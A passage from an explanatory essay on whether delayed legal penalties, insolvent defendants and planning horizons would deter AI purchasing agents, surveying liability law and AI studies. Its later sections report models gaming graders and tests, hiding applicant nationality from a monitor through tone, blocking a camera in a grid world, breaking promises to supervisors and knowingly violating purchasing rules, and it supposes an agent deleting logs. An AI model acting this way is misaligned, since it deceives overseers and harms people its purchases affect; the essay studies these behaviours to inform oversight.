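| 10% | 12% | 3% | $0.18 million |

The agent switches to the cheaper coating once the yearly chance of the defendant disappearing passes about 2%. Like discounting, this risk removes the same fraction of the penalty each year, so a 3% chance raises a 10% discount rate to an effective 13.4%. Lost evidence raises the effective rate further, to about 17.4%, which is above the 16.2% at which the cheaper coating becomes the better deal.

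A constant *h* is a simplification, since new companies fail more often than old ones. It also leaves out failures caused by the harm. *Do Exposure Suits Produce a Race to File?* (Miceli and Segerson, 2002) distinguishes companies that fail for unrelated reasons from those that fail because of the claims. When the claims can cause failure, victims can end up racing to sue before the money runs out. The survival factor describes failure for unrelated reasons, and the ceiling min(*S*, *A*) describes failure caused by the claims.

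Owners can also close a company on purpose. Hansmann and Kraakman explain in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* that American state law commonly lets creditors pursue shareholders for only three to five years after a company dissolves. If the manufacturer dissolved in year 5, its shareholders would be safe by year 10, a decade before the first illness. A buyer who takes over the whole business may inherit its liabilities, so owners do better to sell the machines and buildings separately. Borrowing against the assets also leaves less for victims, because secured lenders get paid first.

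Mason and Swanson (1996), in *Long-term Liability and the Choice of Liquidation*, model "looting", in which shareholders collect a firm's early profits and liquidate it before the liability arrives. They connect looting with abandoned waste sites in America. Mark Roe, a legal scholar they cite, thought it would be uncommon because of the way modern corporations are managed. Managers usually lose their jobs when a firm closes, so they have a reason to keep it open. An AI agent told to maximise the owners' returns might have no such reason.

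In *Against Limited Liability*, LoPucki proposes holding an American company's owners or other controllers liable for its wrongs if they were in control at the time of the wrongful act. They could not then escape liability by closing or selling the company. But if the harm took 34 years to appear, many of them would have died or spent the money by then.

### Small firms in hazardous industries

The best-known evidence that companies arrange to be judgment-proof comes from Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*. They argued that a long delay between exposure and disease gives firms a large liability to avoid and plenty of time to avoid it. A big company could hand its most dangerous work to a small one with few assets. If companies did this, small firms should have multiplied in hazardous industries after American courts made it easier in the early 1970s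 for sick workers to win damages.

Ringleb and Wiggins tested this with a regression on the entry of small firms into American industries between 1967 and 1980. They measured an industry's hazard by how often its workers encountered proven or suspected carcinogens. According to van 't Veld and colleagues, Ringleb and Wiggins found a strong positive association between this measure and small-firm entry.

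The association does not show whether larger companies set up those firms, and Hansmann and Kraakman note that Ringleb and Wiggins do not report how many were subsidiaries and how many were independent. Van 't Veld and colleagues offer a different explanation that does not require large companies to hand off anything. A small firm that would go bankrupt after a serious accident can leave the damage it could not pay for out of its prices, and so undercut a richer rival. This advantage disappears if large firms are sufficiently better at preventing accidents. The two explanations are compatible, and a 1992 study of the same data found more direct evidence that companies in hazardous industries had become less integrated. Federal workplace safety rules also began in the early 1970s, which makes the effect of liability harder to isolate.

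Evidence from oil shipping is mixed on whether greater liability leads firms to shift risk to companies that can't pay for the harm. After the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* spill, Congress passed a law in August 1990 that greatly increased liability for oil spills, and some shipowners prepared to put each tanker in its own company. Van 't Veld and colleagues report that single-ship companies owned 29.6% of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United States in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991, though much of that rise may have come before the law. Brooks (2002), in *Liability and Organizational Choice*, found that oil companies contracted out less after the spill. A nearly insolvent contractor takes less care, and the cost of the extra accidents can exceed what the oil company saves by shifting liability.

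Akey and Appel (2018), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, made a clearer before-and-after comparison using a Supreme Court decision that gave some parent companies more protection from the cost of cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. They compared the change in emissions at the affected subsidiaries with the change elsewhere. Toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9%, apparently because the companies invested less in pollution controls, not because they produced more. This is better evidence than the number of small firms because it measures what companies did about the harm.

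### Johns-Manville and Johnson & Johnson

Johns-Manville, once the largest American asbestos manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in August 1982. It was still a large working business, but it faced about 16,500 asbestos lawsuits and expected many more from people who had not yet fallen ill. Under the court's plan, the company kept operating and a trust, funded partly with the company's shares, took over the claims. The trust first paid claims in full but ran short of money within about two years. It later cut its payments to 10 cents per dollar of a claim's value, and then to 5 cents.

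In their case study of the company, Craig Calhoun and Henryk Hiller concluded that powerful corporations can postpone liability and sometimes escape it. But they did not consider the reorganisation a travesty of justice, because such companies could also compensate people for diseases that take decades to appear. Selling all the company's assets in 1982 would have paid people who were already ill and probably left little for those who fell ill in 2002.

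Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, faced potential claims far larger than it could pay. *Tort Law in a World of Scarce Compensatory Resources* puts them at $40 trillion or more. The company's bankruptcy plan, which the Supreme Court rejected in 2024, offered some people with addictions as little as $3,500. When claims already exceed what a company can pay by this much, another billion dollars of harm adds nothing to the penalty.

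Johnson & Johnson tried to use a subsidiary's bankruptcy to deal with lawsuits over its talcum powder without going bankrupt itself. Tens of thousands of people said the powder had given them cancer, which the company denies. In October 2021, the company used a Texas law to split its consumer business in two and placed the talc claims in a new subsidiary, LTL Management, which filed for bankruptcy two days later. The filing halted the lawsuits. In January 2023, a federal appeals court ordered the case dismissed. It found that LTL was not in financial distress because its parent had promised it about $61.5 billion in funding.

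A second LTL filing failed later that year. A third attempt, through a subsidiary named Red River Talc, ended in March 2025 when a Houston judge rejected the plan, partly because of problems with the claimants' vote. Johnson & Johnson said it would go back to fighting the claims in court. The filings did not cap what it owed, but they delayed many trials by more than a year, which is worth money to a defendant. The first attempt failed because of the promise of funding. A company that separated its risky business 20 years before anyone sued, and promised no funding, would be much harder to stop.

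### Thinly funded AI companies

AI agents make it easier for a company with few assets to do a lot of harm. A one-person business could once buy only as many chemicals as its owner had time to order. With agents, it could make thousands of purchases a week for clients, but its assets might be enough to compensate the victims of only one bad decision.

An agent that shuts down after ten minutes is a smaller problem if a lasting company is legally responsible for it. Sometimes there may be no such company. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) carries the abstract of a law article that sorts deployments into those where one firm builds and runs the agent, those where two known firms do so, and those with no identifiable developer or deployer. In the last group, no defendant can be identified from the start, so a heavier penalty cannot help.

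An A-corp, a proposed type of legal entity run by AI systems, would give victims a defendant to sue. But it could rent its computing power by the hour and pay its profits to its owners every month, leaving almost nothing for a court to seize if the harm appeared in year 20.

A developer can face much larger claims than a single manufacturer because many customers use the same model. If agents built on one model chose the toxic coating for 1,000 manufacturers like the one in the example, the expected harm would be $20 billion. If the developer was liable for all of it but had only $2 billion, it would take only a tenth of the harm into account. Correcting the flaw for half of its customers would save it nothing, because the remaining $10 billion in harm would still bankrupt it. A young developer also has no long record of survival, so its yearly chance of disappearing could easily exceed 3%.

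By contrast, a developer as large as Alphabet, Google's parent company, could easily pay the $20 million from the coating example and might well survive for decades. If it has a 1% chance of disappearing each year, the penalty is still worth $1.22 million in year 0, enough to make the agent buy the safer coating. DuPont and its successors were still paying for PFOA pollution more than 40 years after the 1984 meeting, even though DuPont had moved its Teflon business into a separate company.

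A rich developer adds to deterrence only if courts hold it liable, and in the coating example they might hold only the manufacturer liable. The manufacturer's finances would then limit how much could be collected. The calculation also assumes that the agent's planning horizon is long enough for it to give weight to losses in year 20.

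## How an AI agent's planning horizon changes the penalty

An agent's planning horizon is how far ahead it cares about outcomes, and an agent that can do long tasks does not necessarily have a long one. Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing agent can handle a week's buying without help. Its developer trained it on practice purchases that each lasted an hour and ended with a score, and the manufacturer then tells it to maximise profits over the next 30 years. We cannot infer the agent's planning horizon from either the week it can work alone or the hour over which training rewarded it. A penalty in year 20 counts if the agent adopts the manufacturer's goal, which gives it a 30-year horizon, but not if it cares only about what would have earned a good score in practice.

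People who study AI disagree about how closely an agent's planning horizon matches the period over which its training rewarded it. In a discussion of *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming*, one participant argues that we should expect an agent to want to seek power covertly only if this would benefit it within that period, which is currently short. The other worries that training meant to produce only short-term desires could accidentally produce long-term ones. The first participant accepts that this might happen but objects to treating it as certain.

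### Discount factors and effective horizons

Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that scored well. The discount factor, written *γ*, works as it does for penalties, except that it applies to each step the program takes instead of each year. If *R*₀ is the reward for the current step and *R*₁ the reward for the next, training pushes the agent to maximise

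*R*₀ + *γR*₁ + *γ*²*R*₂ + …

Adding up the weights on all the steps gives the effective horizon:

1 + *γ* + *γ*² + … = 1 / (1 − *γ*)

A discount rate of 10% a year corresponds to a yearly discount factor of 1/1.10, or 0.909, and an effective horizon of 11 years. The agent still gives some weight to outcomes beyond that horizon, valuing a dollar in year 20 at about 15 cents. With a discount factor of zero, the effective horizon is a single step, and the agent gives no weight to anything after it.

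A discount factor means little until one knows how long a step lasts. At 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps, which is a century if each step takes a year and less than two hours if each takes a minute. An agent that acts once a minute would need a discount factor of about 0.9999998 to discount at 10% a year. One also can't tell from the discount factor used in training how a finished agent will weigh real dollars and years. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) found in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* that language models discounted the future less steeply than people, but not consistently.

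### Three agents and the cheaper coating

With a 50% chance of proof and a 54% chance that the manufacturer survives, the expected payment from the $20 million penalty is $5.4 million in year 20. The value of that payment in year 0 depends on the agent.

| Agent | Effective horizon | Weight on $1 in year 20 | Penalty's value in year 0 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts only the current year | 1 year | $0 | $0 | Cheaper coating |
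| Discounts at 10% | 11 years | $0.15 | $0.81 million | Cheaper coating |
| Discounts at 3% | 34 years | $0.55 | $3.0 million | Safer coating |

The choice changes at a discount rate of about 8.8%, or an effective horizon of roughly 12 years. A court could deter the agent that discounts at 10% by awarding $25 million instead of $20 million, provided the manufacturer could pay. No award deters the myopic agent, because it gives future penalties zero weight.

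In practice, a very impatient agent can be as hard to deter as a myopic one. An agent that discounts at 35% a year, the rate Mastrobuoni and Rivers estimated for Italian offenders, gives the penalty some weight, but the award would have to reach about $1.5 billion to change its choice, and few manufacturers could pay that much.

### How a late penalty can enter an agent's choice

A lawsuit in year 20 cannot alter the training of the agent that bought the toxic coating in year 0. A developer might use the case to train a later model, but by then the first victims are ill. To teach an agent about a late penalty, the developer has to apply that penalty during training. In a simulated business, 20 years can pass in an hour, so an agent that picks the toxic coating can lose points before the practice run ends. The agent might not apply that lesson to a real purchase, where there is no simulated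 court to penalize it. A grader could also deduct points immediately for the illness the coating is expected to cause.

The agent may instead know about the penalty and work out how it would affect its goals. If its goal is the manufacturer's profit, it can apply whatever discount rate the manufacturer uses, and its own patience hardly matters. The wording of the instruction then matters, because an agent that faithfully follows an order to cut this year's costs ignores a loss in year 20, even if it can calculate that loss. An agent with its own goals could care about the penalty if it would take money or computing power that the agent expects to need decades later.

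Kolt doubts that sanctions on AI agents will work reliably. A court might order someone to disable or modify an agent, or to confiscate its assets, but an agent's motives may differ so much from those of people and companies that the threat has no effect. Developers may also be reluctant to build in sanctions that could cost them business.

An agent trained to respect the law would not need the threat of a penalty to obey it. Kolt contrasts Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man", who cares only about the law's material consequences, with people who take what H. L. A. Hart called an "internal point of view" and use legal rules as standards for judging their own conduct. An agent with the internal point of view would reject the cheaper coating because buying it is negligent, whether it discounted future penalties at 3% or 300%. The prospect of lost evidence or an insolvent defendant would not change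 its decision either.

This would solve most of the problem if developers could do it, but Kolt calls it a tall order. AI agents often find shortcuts that satisfy a measurement without serving its purpose, so an agent that passes every test of lawfulness may have learned only to pass the tests. Even an agent that respects the law could cause harm that no law covers, such as harm from a slow poison that no regulator has yet studied. Kolt quotes the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagines giving an AI all the world's financial information and laws and the goal of "maximum profit legally". Schneier expects it to find new ways around the rules, some of which people may never notice.

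### Agents that care about their grade

Training may also produce an agent that pursues a good grade more than what its developers intended. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking and measure it by how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader can be a program that scores the model in training, a test, or a monitor during use.

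Researchers studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents describing a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who preferred honesty. They trained a second copy on documents that reversed these preferences. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

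The growing gap is good evidence that this training run made the model more sensitive to its grader, but other models may develop differently. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect in Olmo 3 and did not find it. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after a similar kind of training.

One proposed explanation for such differences is the variety of the training tasks. Seeking reward works on almost any graded task, whereas a habit suited to one task may be useless on the next. The mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is rare at first. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure the training pressures that make such traits more or less common, which could be used to test this explanation. Redwood Research's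 *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of several motives that training could favour, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

Whether a reward-seeker would care about a lawsuit in year 20 depends on why it wants the reward. Højmark and colleagues distinguish terminal reward-seekers, which want approval for its own sake, from instrumental ones, which want approval in order to protect some other aim, such as avoiding modification. A court would award damages long after the purchasing agent had received its grade, so a terminal reward-seeker has no reason to consider them unless the grader does. An instrumental reward-seeker could care about the damages if losing the case would threaten its aim. But Højmark and colleagues point out that such an agent has no reason to keep satisfying graders who can no longer affect what it cares about. The manufacturer could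 not tell from good grades which kind of agent it had.

The experiment also suggests that changing what a reward-seeker believes about its grader can change its behavior. The late version mostly kept its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Similarly, a purchasing agent that believes its grader deducts the expected cost of future illness should avoid the cheaper coating, even if it cares nothing about year 20.

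The agent would have to believe this during real purchases too, and an experiment at Anthropic shows why that matters. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Qi and colleagues trained a version of the company's Claude model on the worst graded tasks they could find. The model learned to cheat on graded tasks, but on requests unrelated to grading it behaved no worse than the ordinary version, and it refused, for example, to help with a terrorist plot. When the researchers told it that it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible, they could get it to do things it had refused. An agent's behavior when it is graded may therefore be a poor guide to its behavior when it isn't, and vice versa.

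### Short horizons and long schemes

A patient agent has a reason to avoid harm that will be expensive in year 20, but also a reason to plan for decades in ways its principal would not approve of. It might delete the purchasing logs or delay a harm until claims are likely to lapse. In a 2024 article in *Science*, which Kolt cites, Michael Cohen and colleagues warned about AI agents that plan over long periods. One response is to train agents that do not look far ahead.

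Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed a method for this at Google DeepMind. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early action can earn credit for rewards that arrive later, so an agent can learn to prepare a trick in one step and profit from it in another. MONA sets the discount factor to zero. To keep the agent useful, an overseer adds a second reward for how helpful each action seems for the future:

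reward = immediate reward + overseer's approval

An agent trained on an overseer's judgment of each step can carry out a long plan, but the foresight comes from the overseer. The agent learns to take steps that look sensible to the overseer and is not rewarded for how the whole plan turns out.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings:

- **Writing code.** A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, which it had to get past its own tests. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, then poor code that passed them. With MONA, it earned a lower measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.
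- **Reviewing loans.** A model had to rewrite an application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The ordinary model learned to pass on the nationality through the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality did not catch this. The MONA model scored about as well as anyone could without using nationality.
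- **Moving boxes.** In a simple grid world, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, after which a camera would end the game. An agent with a longer horizon blocked the camera with one box and then collected points for both. The MONA agent did not.

In the grid world, the researchers also varied the horizon and the quality of the overseer's foresight. Longer horizons made cheating more likely, but when the overseer's foresight was poor, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Training with MONA can also mean missing useful discoveries. In 2016, a move that experts at first took for a blunder helped the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and an agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend the method for the systems of 2025, because they developed it for later systems whose plans people may be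 unable to judge.

These experiments are good evidence that a short horizon removes the reward for schemes that need several steps. However, two of the three had only two steps, and none involved a harm that took years to appear. Buying the toxic coating takes a single action, and the saving arrives immediately. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA does not prevent a single harmful action that earns a high reward, so it would discourage the purchase only if the overseer marked it down.

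### When a patient principal can stand in for a myopic agent

A myopic agent, with a horizon of one step, in effect takes on its overseer's discount rate. Suppose the manufacturer is the overseer and discounts at 3%. It credits the cheaper coating with the $1 million saving and deducts $3.0 million for the expected penalty, which gives the purchase a score of minus $2.0 million, so even a myopic agent learns to buy the safer coating. At 10%, the purchase scores plus $0.19 million and the agent learns to buy the cheaper one.

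The overseer has to forecast the harm instead of waiting to observe it. Farquhar and colleagues found that when they based approval in the loan task on the outcome of a simulated decision, cheating returned because the model learned to influence that outcome. Relying on forecasts loses very little when the harm is latent, since nobody can wait 20 years to score a purchase.

A patient overseer also needs to know about the risk. At a 3% discount rate, the manufacturer would reject the coating if it estimated each person's chance of illness at 0.7% or more. The true figure is 2%, so the manufacturer could underestimate the danger considerably and still choose correctly. But if only the agent has seen the toxicity data, the manufacturer may not suspect any danger, and the agent has no reason to mention it. An agent rewarded for approval gains by making its choices look good, and MONA does not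 remove that incentive. The manufacturer would need to get the data from another source, such as the supplier or an independent laboratory.

The people who oversee the agent must also be patient. A company may plan for 30 years but pay its purchasing manager a bonus based on this year's savings. If the manager scores the agent by those savings, the manager passes on a one-year horizon. Most companies buy agents that someone else trained, so they would have to approve risky purchases in advance or rely on the developer to have used a patient overseer.

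Nobody can review thousands of purchases a week by hand. The manufacturer could review only those that might cause latent harm, such as the purchase of a new chemical, but someone would first have to identify them. Farquhar and colleagues allow for AI overseers, and for much slower methods during training, including prediction markets and whole research projects. An AI overseer could check every purchase, but if it also considered only this year's costs, it would approve the cheaper coating.

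## Experiments on AI agents, penalties and delay

Researchers have tested how AI agents respond to stated penalties and, in separate studies, how language models choose between money now and money later. No published experiment appears to vary how long a penalty takes to arrive, but the existing studies give some idea of how a purchasing agent might respond to a fine due in year 20.

### A fine for choosing the cheaper supplier

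Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, ran an experiment much like the coating example. They gave twelve language models the role of purchasing assistant at an invented company, where an employee asked which of five vendors should supply printer toner. Three vendors charged between $2,800 and $3,100 but were not certified to ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. The two certified vendors charged $5,200 and $5,800, took longer to deliver and had worse reviews.

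The assistant's instructions included a note from the legal department about a state regulation on purchases over $1,000. One version said the regulation required certified vendors, another mentioned only that a regulation existed, and a third said following it was optional. The note also either left out enforcement or described a random audit and one of three fines. To estimate the expected fines, the researchers converted the wording about audits into rough probabilities, which the models never saw.

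| Fine | Chance of being flagged, as worded | Approximate expected fine |
|---|---|---|
| $2,400 | "unlikely but possible" | $480 |
| $4,800 | "possible" | $2,400 |
| $7,200 | "likely" | $5,760 |

The cheapest certified vendor cost $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. Under Becker's rule, an assistant that cared only about money would therefore break the regulation at the small fine, be indifferent at the medium one and comply at the large one, regardless of how the note described the regulation.

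Each model faced each of the twelve combinations 25 times. Overall compliance ranged from 43.5% for GLM 4.7 Flash, a small Chinese model, to 89.5% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Neither benchmark scores nor the developers' descriptions of their training predicted a model's compliance rate.

The most surprising results came from the version that required certified vendors. The table shows how often five of the models complied with it.

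| Model | No fine mentioned | Small fine | Medium fine | Large fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 86% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 48% | 96% | 100% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% | 70% | 93% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% | 92% | 92% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Mentioning a small, unlikely fine made Gemini and Gemma much less likely to comply than mentioning no fine, and both drops are far too large to be due to chance. Of the other ten models, five stayed at 100% compliance and five had drops small enough to be due to chance, given 25 trials. Okamoto and colleagues overstate these results when they write in their introduction that penalty information substantially reduced compliance in every model.

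### Why a small fine can backfire

Okamoto and colleagues compare the effect to Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini's study of daycare centres. When the centres began fining parents who collected their children late, more parents came late, apparently because they saw the fine as the price of permission. An assistant given only a rule has no fine to weigh against the saving from breaking it. Once the note mentions a $2,400 fine that the company will probably never pay, the assistant can compare it with a guaranteed saving of $2,400 and conclude that breaking the rule is worth it.

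The optional version of the note gives this reading some support, because mentioning the small fine there raised compliance in ten of the twelve models, from 0% to 74% for GPT-OSS. A price should raise compliance where there was no obligation to begin with. But an assistant that only compared prices would have ignored an expected fine of $480, so GPT-OSS must also have been responding to something else.

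The note may also have suggested that nobody took the regulation seriously, since it said that audits were unlikely to catch a violation. The experiment raised the fine and the odds of an audit together, so it cannot separate the two explanations. *Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) offers a hint that word of weak enforcement can be enough to increase simulated crime. Language models played people who had a chance to steal, commit assault or take part in the sex trade. The crime rate fell as the characters expected more severe punishment. But when they believed that people rarely got into trouble, the rate was much higher than when the researchers said nothing about punishment.

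Larger fines restored compliance when the note required certified vendors, and at the large fine every model complied at least 92% of the time. Larger fines had much less effect when the note called the regulation optional. Gemini then complied only 18% of the time and GLM 27%, although the expected fine was more than twice the saving. Becker's rule cannot explain these violations, because they lost the company money in expectation.

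Telling the assistant to count fines as costs did not fix this. In one variation, a board policy told it to include fines in the total cost and to put savings first only if the expected fine was less than the extra cost of compliance. With the large fine, the policy therefore favoured a certified vendor, but Gemini and Gemma never chose one, and Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek and Kimi K2.5 did so 4% of the time. These models seem to have followed the policy's emphasis on saving money without doing the calculation it required. A manufacturer therefore can't rely on such an instruction to make its purchasing agent consider expected penalties.

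News of an actual fine worked much better. When the fine was small and the note only reported the regulation, Grok complied 8% of the time and Gemini 12%. When the employee mentioned that another office had just paid a $4,800 fine for a similar order, compliance rose to 92% for Grok and 80% for Gemini. With a latent harm, such news may not come for decades, because nobody pays until somebody falls ill.

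### Audits and punishment by other agents

The prospect of an audit has had uneven effects in other work too. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave five models 20 programming tasks in which one test contradicted the written specification, so an agent could pass every test only by cheating. In half of the runs, they told the agent that a human auditor would review every change. This cut cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 97% to 75% but made little difference to DeepSeek V4 Pro or Qwen3.7-Plus. The two Claude models never cheated. Pooled across the five models, the effect was too weak to pass the statistical test they had registered in advance.

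A clear instruction was more effective. When Ozer and Nti told seven models that the specification took priority over the tests, none cheated in 280 attempts. The instruction also said that reporting the conflict was an acceptable outcome, which removed the main reason to cheat. A purchasing agent does not have that option if its manager wants the saving.

Punishment by other agents does not necessarily make agents more cooperative, either. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) had models play a public goods game, in which each player decides how much to pay into a pot that benefits everyone. People often contribute more when players can pay to punish one another, but the models did not, partly because the players who gave the most tended to receive the most punishment.

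### How patient language models are

To measure patience, researchers usually ask a model to choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. A common test, the Kirby questionnaire, has 27 such choices. Someone who takes $11 today over $30 in a week is very impatient, while someone who takes $54 today over $55 in 117 days is hardly impatient. The answers give a value for *k*, the measure of impatience in the hyperbolic formula, expressed here per day instead of per year.

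Rios-Sialer and colleagues found discount rates (*k*) below 0.005 for the language models they tested, three to eight times lower than the human benchmark of about 0.013. Ozer and Nti gave the same questionnaire to seven newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and found similar values, typically between 0.0003 and 0.006.

*Can LLMs Capture Intertemporal Preferences?* (Goli and Singh, 2023) found that two early models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, were less patient than people. The models chose between 1,000 tokens in one month and a larger number up to three years later. GPT-3.5 was no more willing to wait when the yearly interest rate was 200% than when it was 5%. GPT-4 responded to the interest rate, and it became more patient when it had to explain its choice. Both models were more patient in languages such as German and Mandarin, which can describe the future in the present tense.

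The tests differed in their sums, delays and wording, so they don't establish that models have become more patient since 2023. Goli and Singh also asked the models to answer as survey participants, so their results may reflect how well GPT-4 imitated a person. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports that models' answers to questions about preferences generally become more human-like as they become larger or more advanced. If that held for patience, the newest models should be close to the human benchmark, but they are well below it.

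### Patience that changes with the question

A model's patience on one questionnaire poorly predicts its patience elsewhere. When Ozer and Nti told models to think of themselves as under pressure, this made the average *k* 2.8 times as high if the instruction opened a new conversation, and 12.6 times as high if it followed a set of answers the model had just given. They suspect that a model interprets a repeated question as a request for a different answer. GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not change their answers when the instruction opened a new conversation.

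Step-by-step reasoning can also make a model more or less patient. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that it made a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model favour the present more, but made an 8-billion-parameter version more patient. For some models, a discount rate may not describe the behaviour at all. A consistent discounter becomes more willing to wait as the reward for waiting grows, but *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that most of the models tested did not reliably do so.

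Economists can also infer patience from behaviour in a longer task. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve study, gave models a simulated job search in which they accepted or rejected offers. Rejecting a job means giving up a wage now for the chance of a better one later, so a patient searcher should hold out for more. The researchers could calculate discount factors from these decisions, but the decisions were more fragile than the models' choices in simple games about sharing money and fitted a single consistent preference less well.

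A purchasing agent's own patience may matter less than whether it adopts its principal's. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) told twelve models to be either future-oriented or present-oriented, then offered them choices such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks. Some models, including GPT-4o, became less patient when told to be future-oriented. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini changed their choices substantially in the instructed direction. Both are reasoning models, so newer agents may do better, since most of them reason before acting.

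A principal might gain more control by training a model or directly changing its internal activity. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, trained an open model to have a chosen attitude to risk, and its investment choices closely matched the target. They did not study delay, but attitudes to risk and delay may be linked. Leng and Nguyen, in *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*, found that pushing a model's internal activity towards risk-seeking also made it more patient, the opposite of the usual pattern in people. Training an agent to avoid risk could therefore make it give less weight to late penalties. Rios-Sialer and colleagues changed time preference directly in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, making it about 3.4 times as likely to favour long-term answers over short-term ones, though stronger changes made its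 writing worse.

Even a chosen preference might not hold in every situation. Buchanan and Foster found that models' choices between investments changed with the order of the options or the addition of a clearly worse one. The models usually ranked the investments the same way, but the strength of their preference shifted, which matters when two options are nearly equal. In the coating example, an agent that discounted at 10% valued the penalty at $0.81 million, against a saving of $1 million, so a small shift could change its decision.

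### What these rates would mean in year 20

Suppose the manufacturer is certain to pay $20 million in year 20 and its agent discounts the payment at a rate measured by the Kirby questionnaire.

| Source of the rate | *k* per day | Penalty's value in year 0 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human benchmark | 0.013 | $0.21 million | Cheaper coating |
| Least patient model in Ozer and Nti | 0.006 | $0.45 million | Cheaper coating |
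| Upper limit in Rios-Sialer and colleagues | 0.005 | $0.53 million | Cheaper coating |
| Most patient model in Ozer and Nti | 0.0003 | $6.3 million | Safer coating |

The choice changes at a *k* of about 0.0026, so a model can be several times more patient than people and still buy the cheaper coating. This is a reason not to be reassured by the finding that models discount less steeply than people.

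However, the table is a poor forecast of what an agent would do. The longest delay in the Kirby questionnaire is about six months, and extending the curve to 20 years assumes that it keeps its shape. The questionnaire also uses small sums, and Mazyaki and colleagues cite evidence that people discount large sums less steeply. Few firms would discount $20 million as steeply as in the human row.

The questionnaire also cannot be used to identify a model that does not discount at all. Any model that always chooses the larger, later reward is assigned the lowest possible *k*, 0.00016, at which the penalty would be worth $9.2 million. In an early trial by Ozer and Nti, a Qwen model chose the later reward on all 27 questions, and its stated reason was that an AI has no immediate need for money.

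These tests concern rewards, but a penalty is a loss. People tend to discount losses less than gains, and if models do the same, the true values would be higher than those in the table. More fundamentally, the money in the tests is imaginary and would belong to the model, while the purchasing agent in the coating example spends its principal's money.

An agent must also consider whether a payment will arrive within its principal's planning horizon. Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested this by offering models $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years. When the prompt set a deadline of one to five years, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model still chose the larger sum about half the time, and its choice depended mainly on the order of the options. Of 30 models, only leading commercial ones such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 chose correctly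 at least 95% of the time. More capable models seem to have largely stopped making this mistake.

### Losses that arrive weeks later

*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) tested whether 16 models would act on delayed losses while buying fruit and vegetables for a simulated wholesaler over 90 days. In some versions, restaurants that received incomplete deliveries cut their later orders. If a customer's deliveries were 10% short for three weeks, the wholesaler eventually lost two-thirds of that customer's business. An agent could prevent this by paying for emergency supplies, but nobody told it that customers would react, so it had to work that out from the records.

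Only three of the 16 models made more money than a simple fixed buying rule. The researchers also read the agents' notes and reasoning for nine models. The agents linked falling orders to their own short deliveries in 69 of 323 runs where customers could react. They also protected all six customers within three days of making that link in only 12 runs. Grok 4.7 made the link in 26 runs but did not protect all six customers within three days in any of them.

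The researchers also compared these runs with others in which customers did not react. If the agents had learned from the losses, they should have increased protection more when customers reacted. The increases between day 14 and day 88 differed by only 1.5 percentage points on average, and no single model showed a clear effect. Part of the reason is that some agents had little room to improve. GPT-6 Astra, for example, already covered 93.5% of its customers' product lines by day 14.

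The purchasing experiment showed a similar gap between what agents knew and what they did. Okamoto and colleagues classified 6,743 recommendations that broke the regulation and found that 96% mentioned it. An agent might likewise write that a coating could cost its principal $20 million in year 20 and order the coating anyway.

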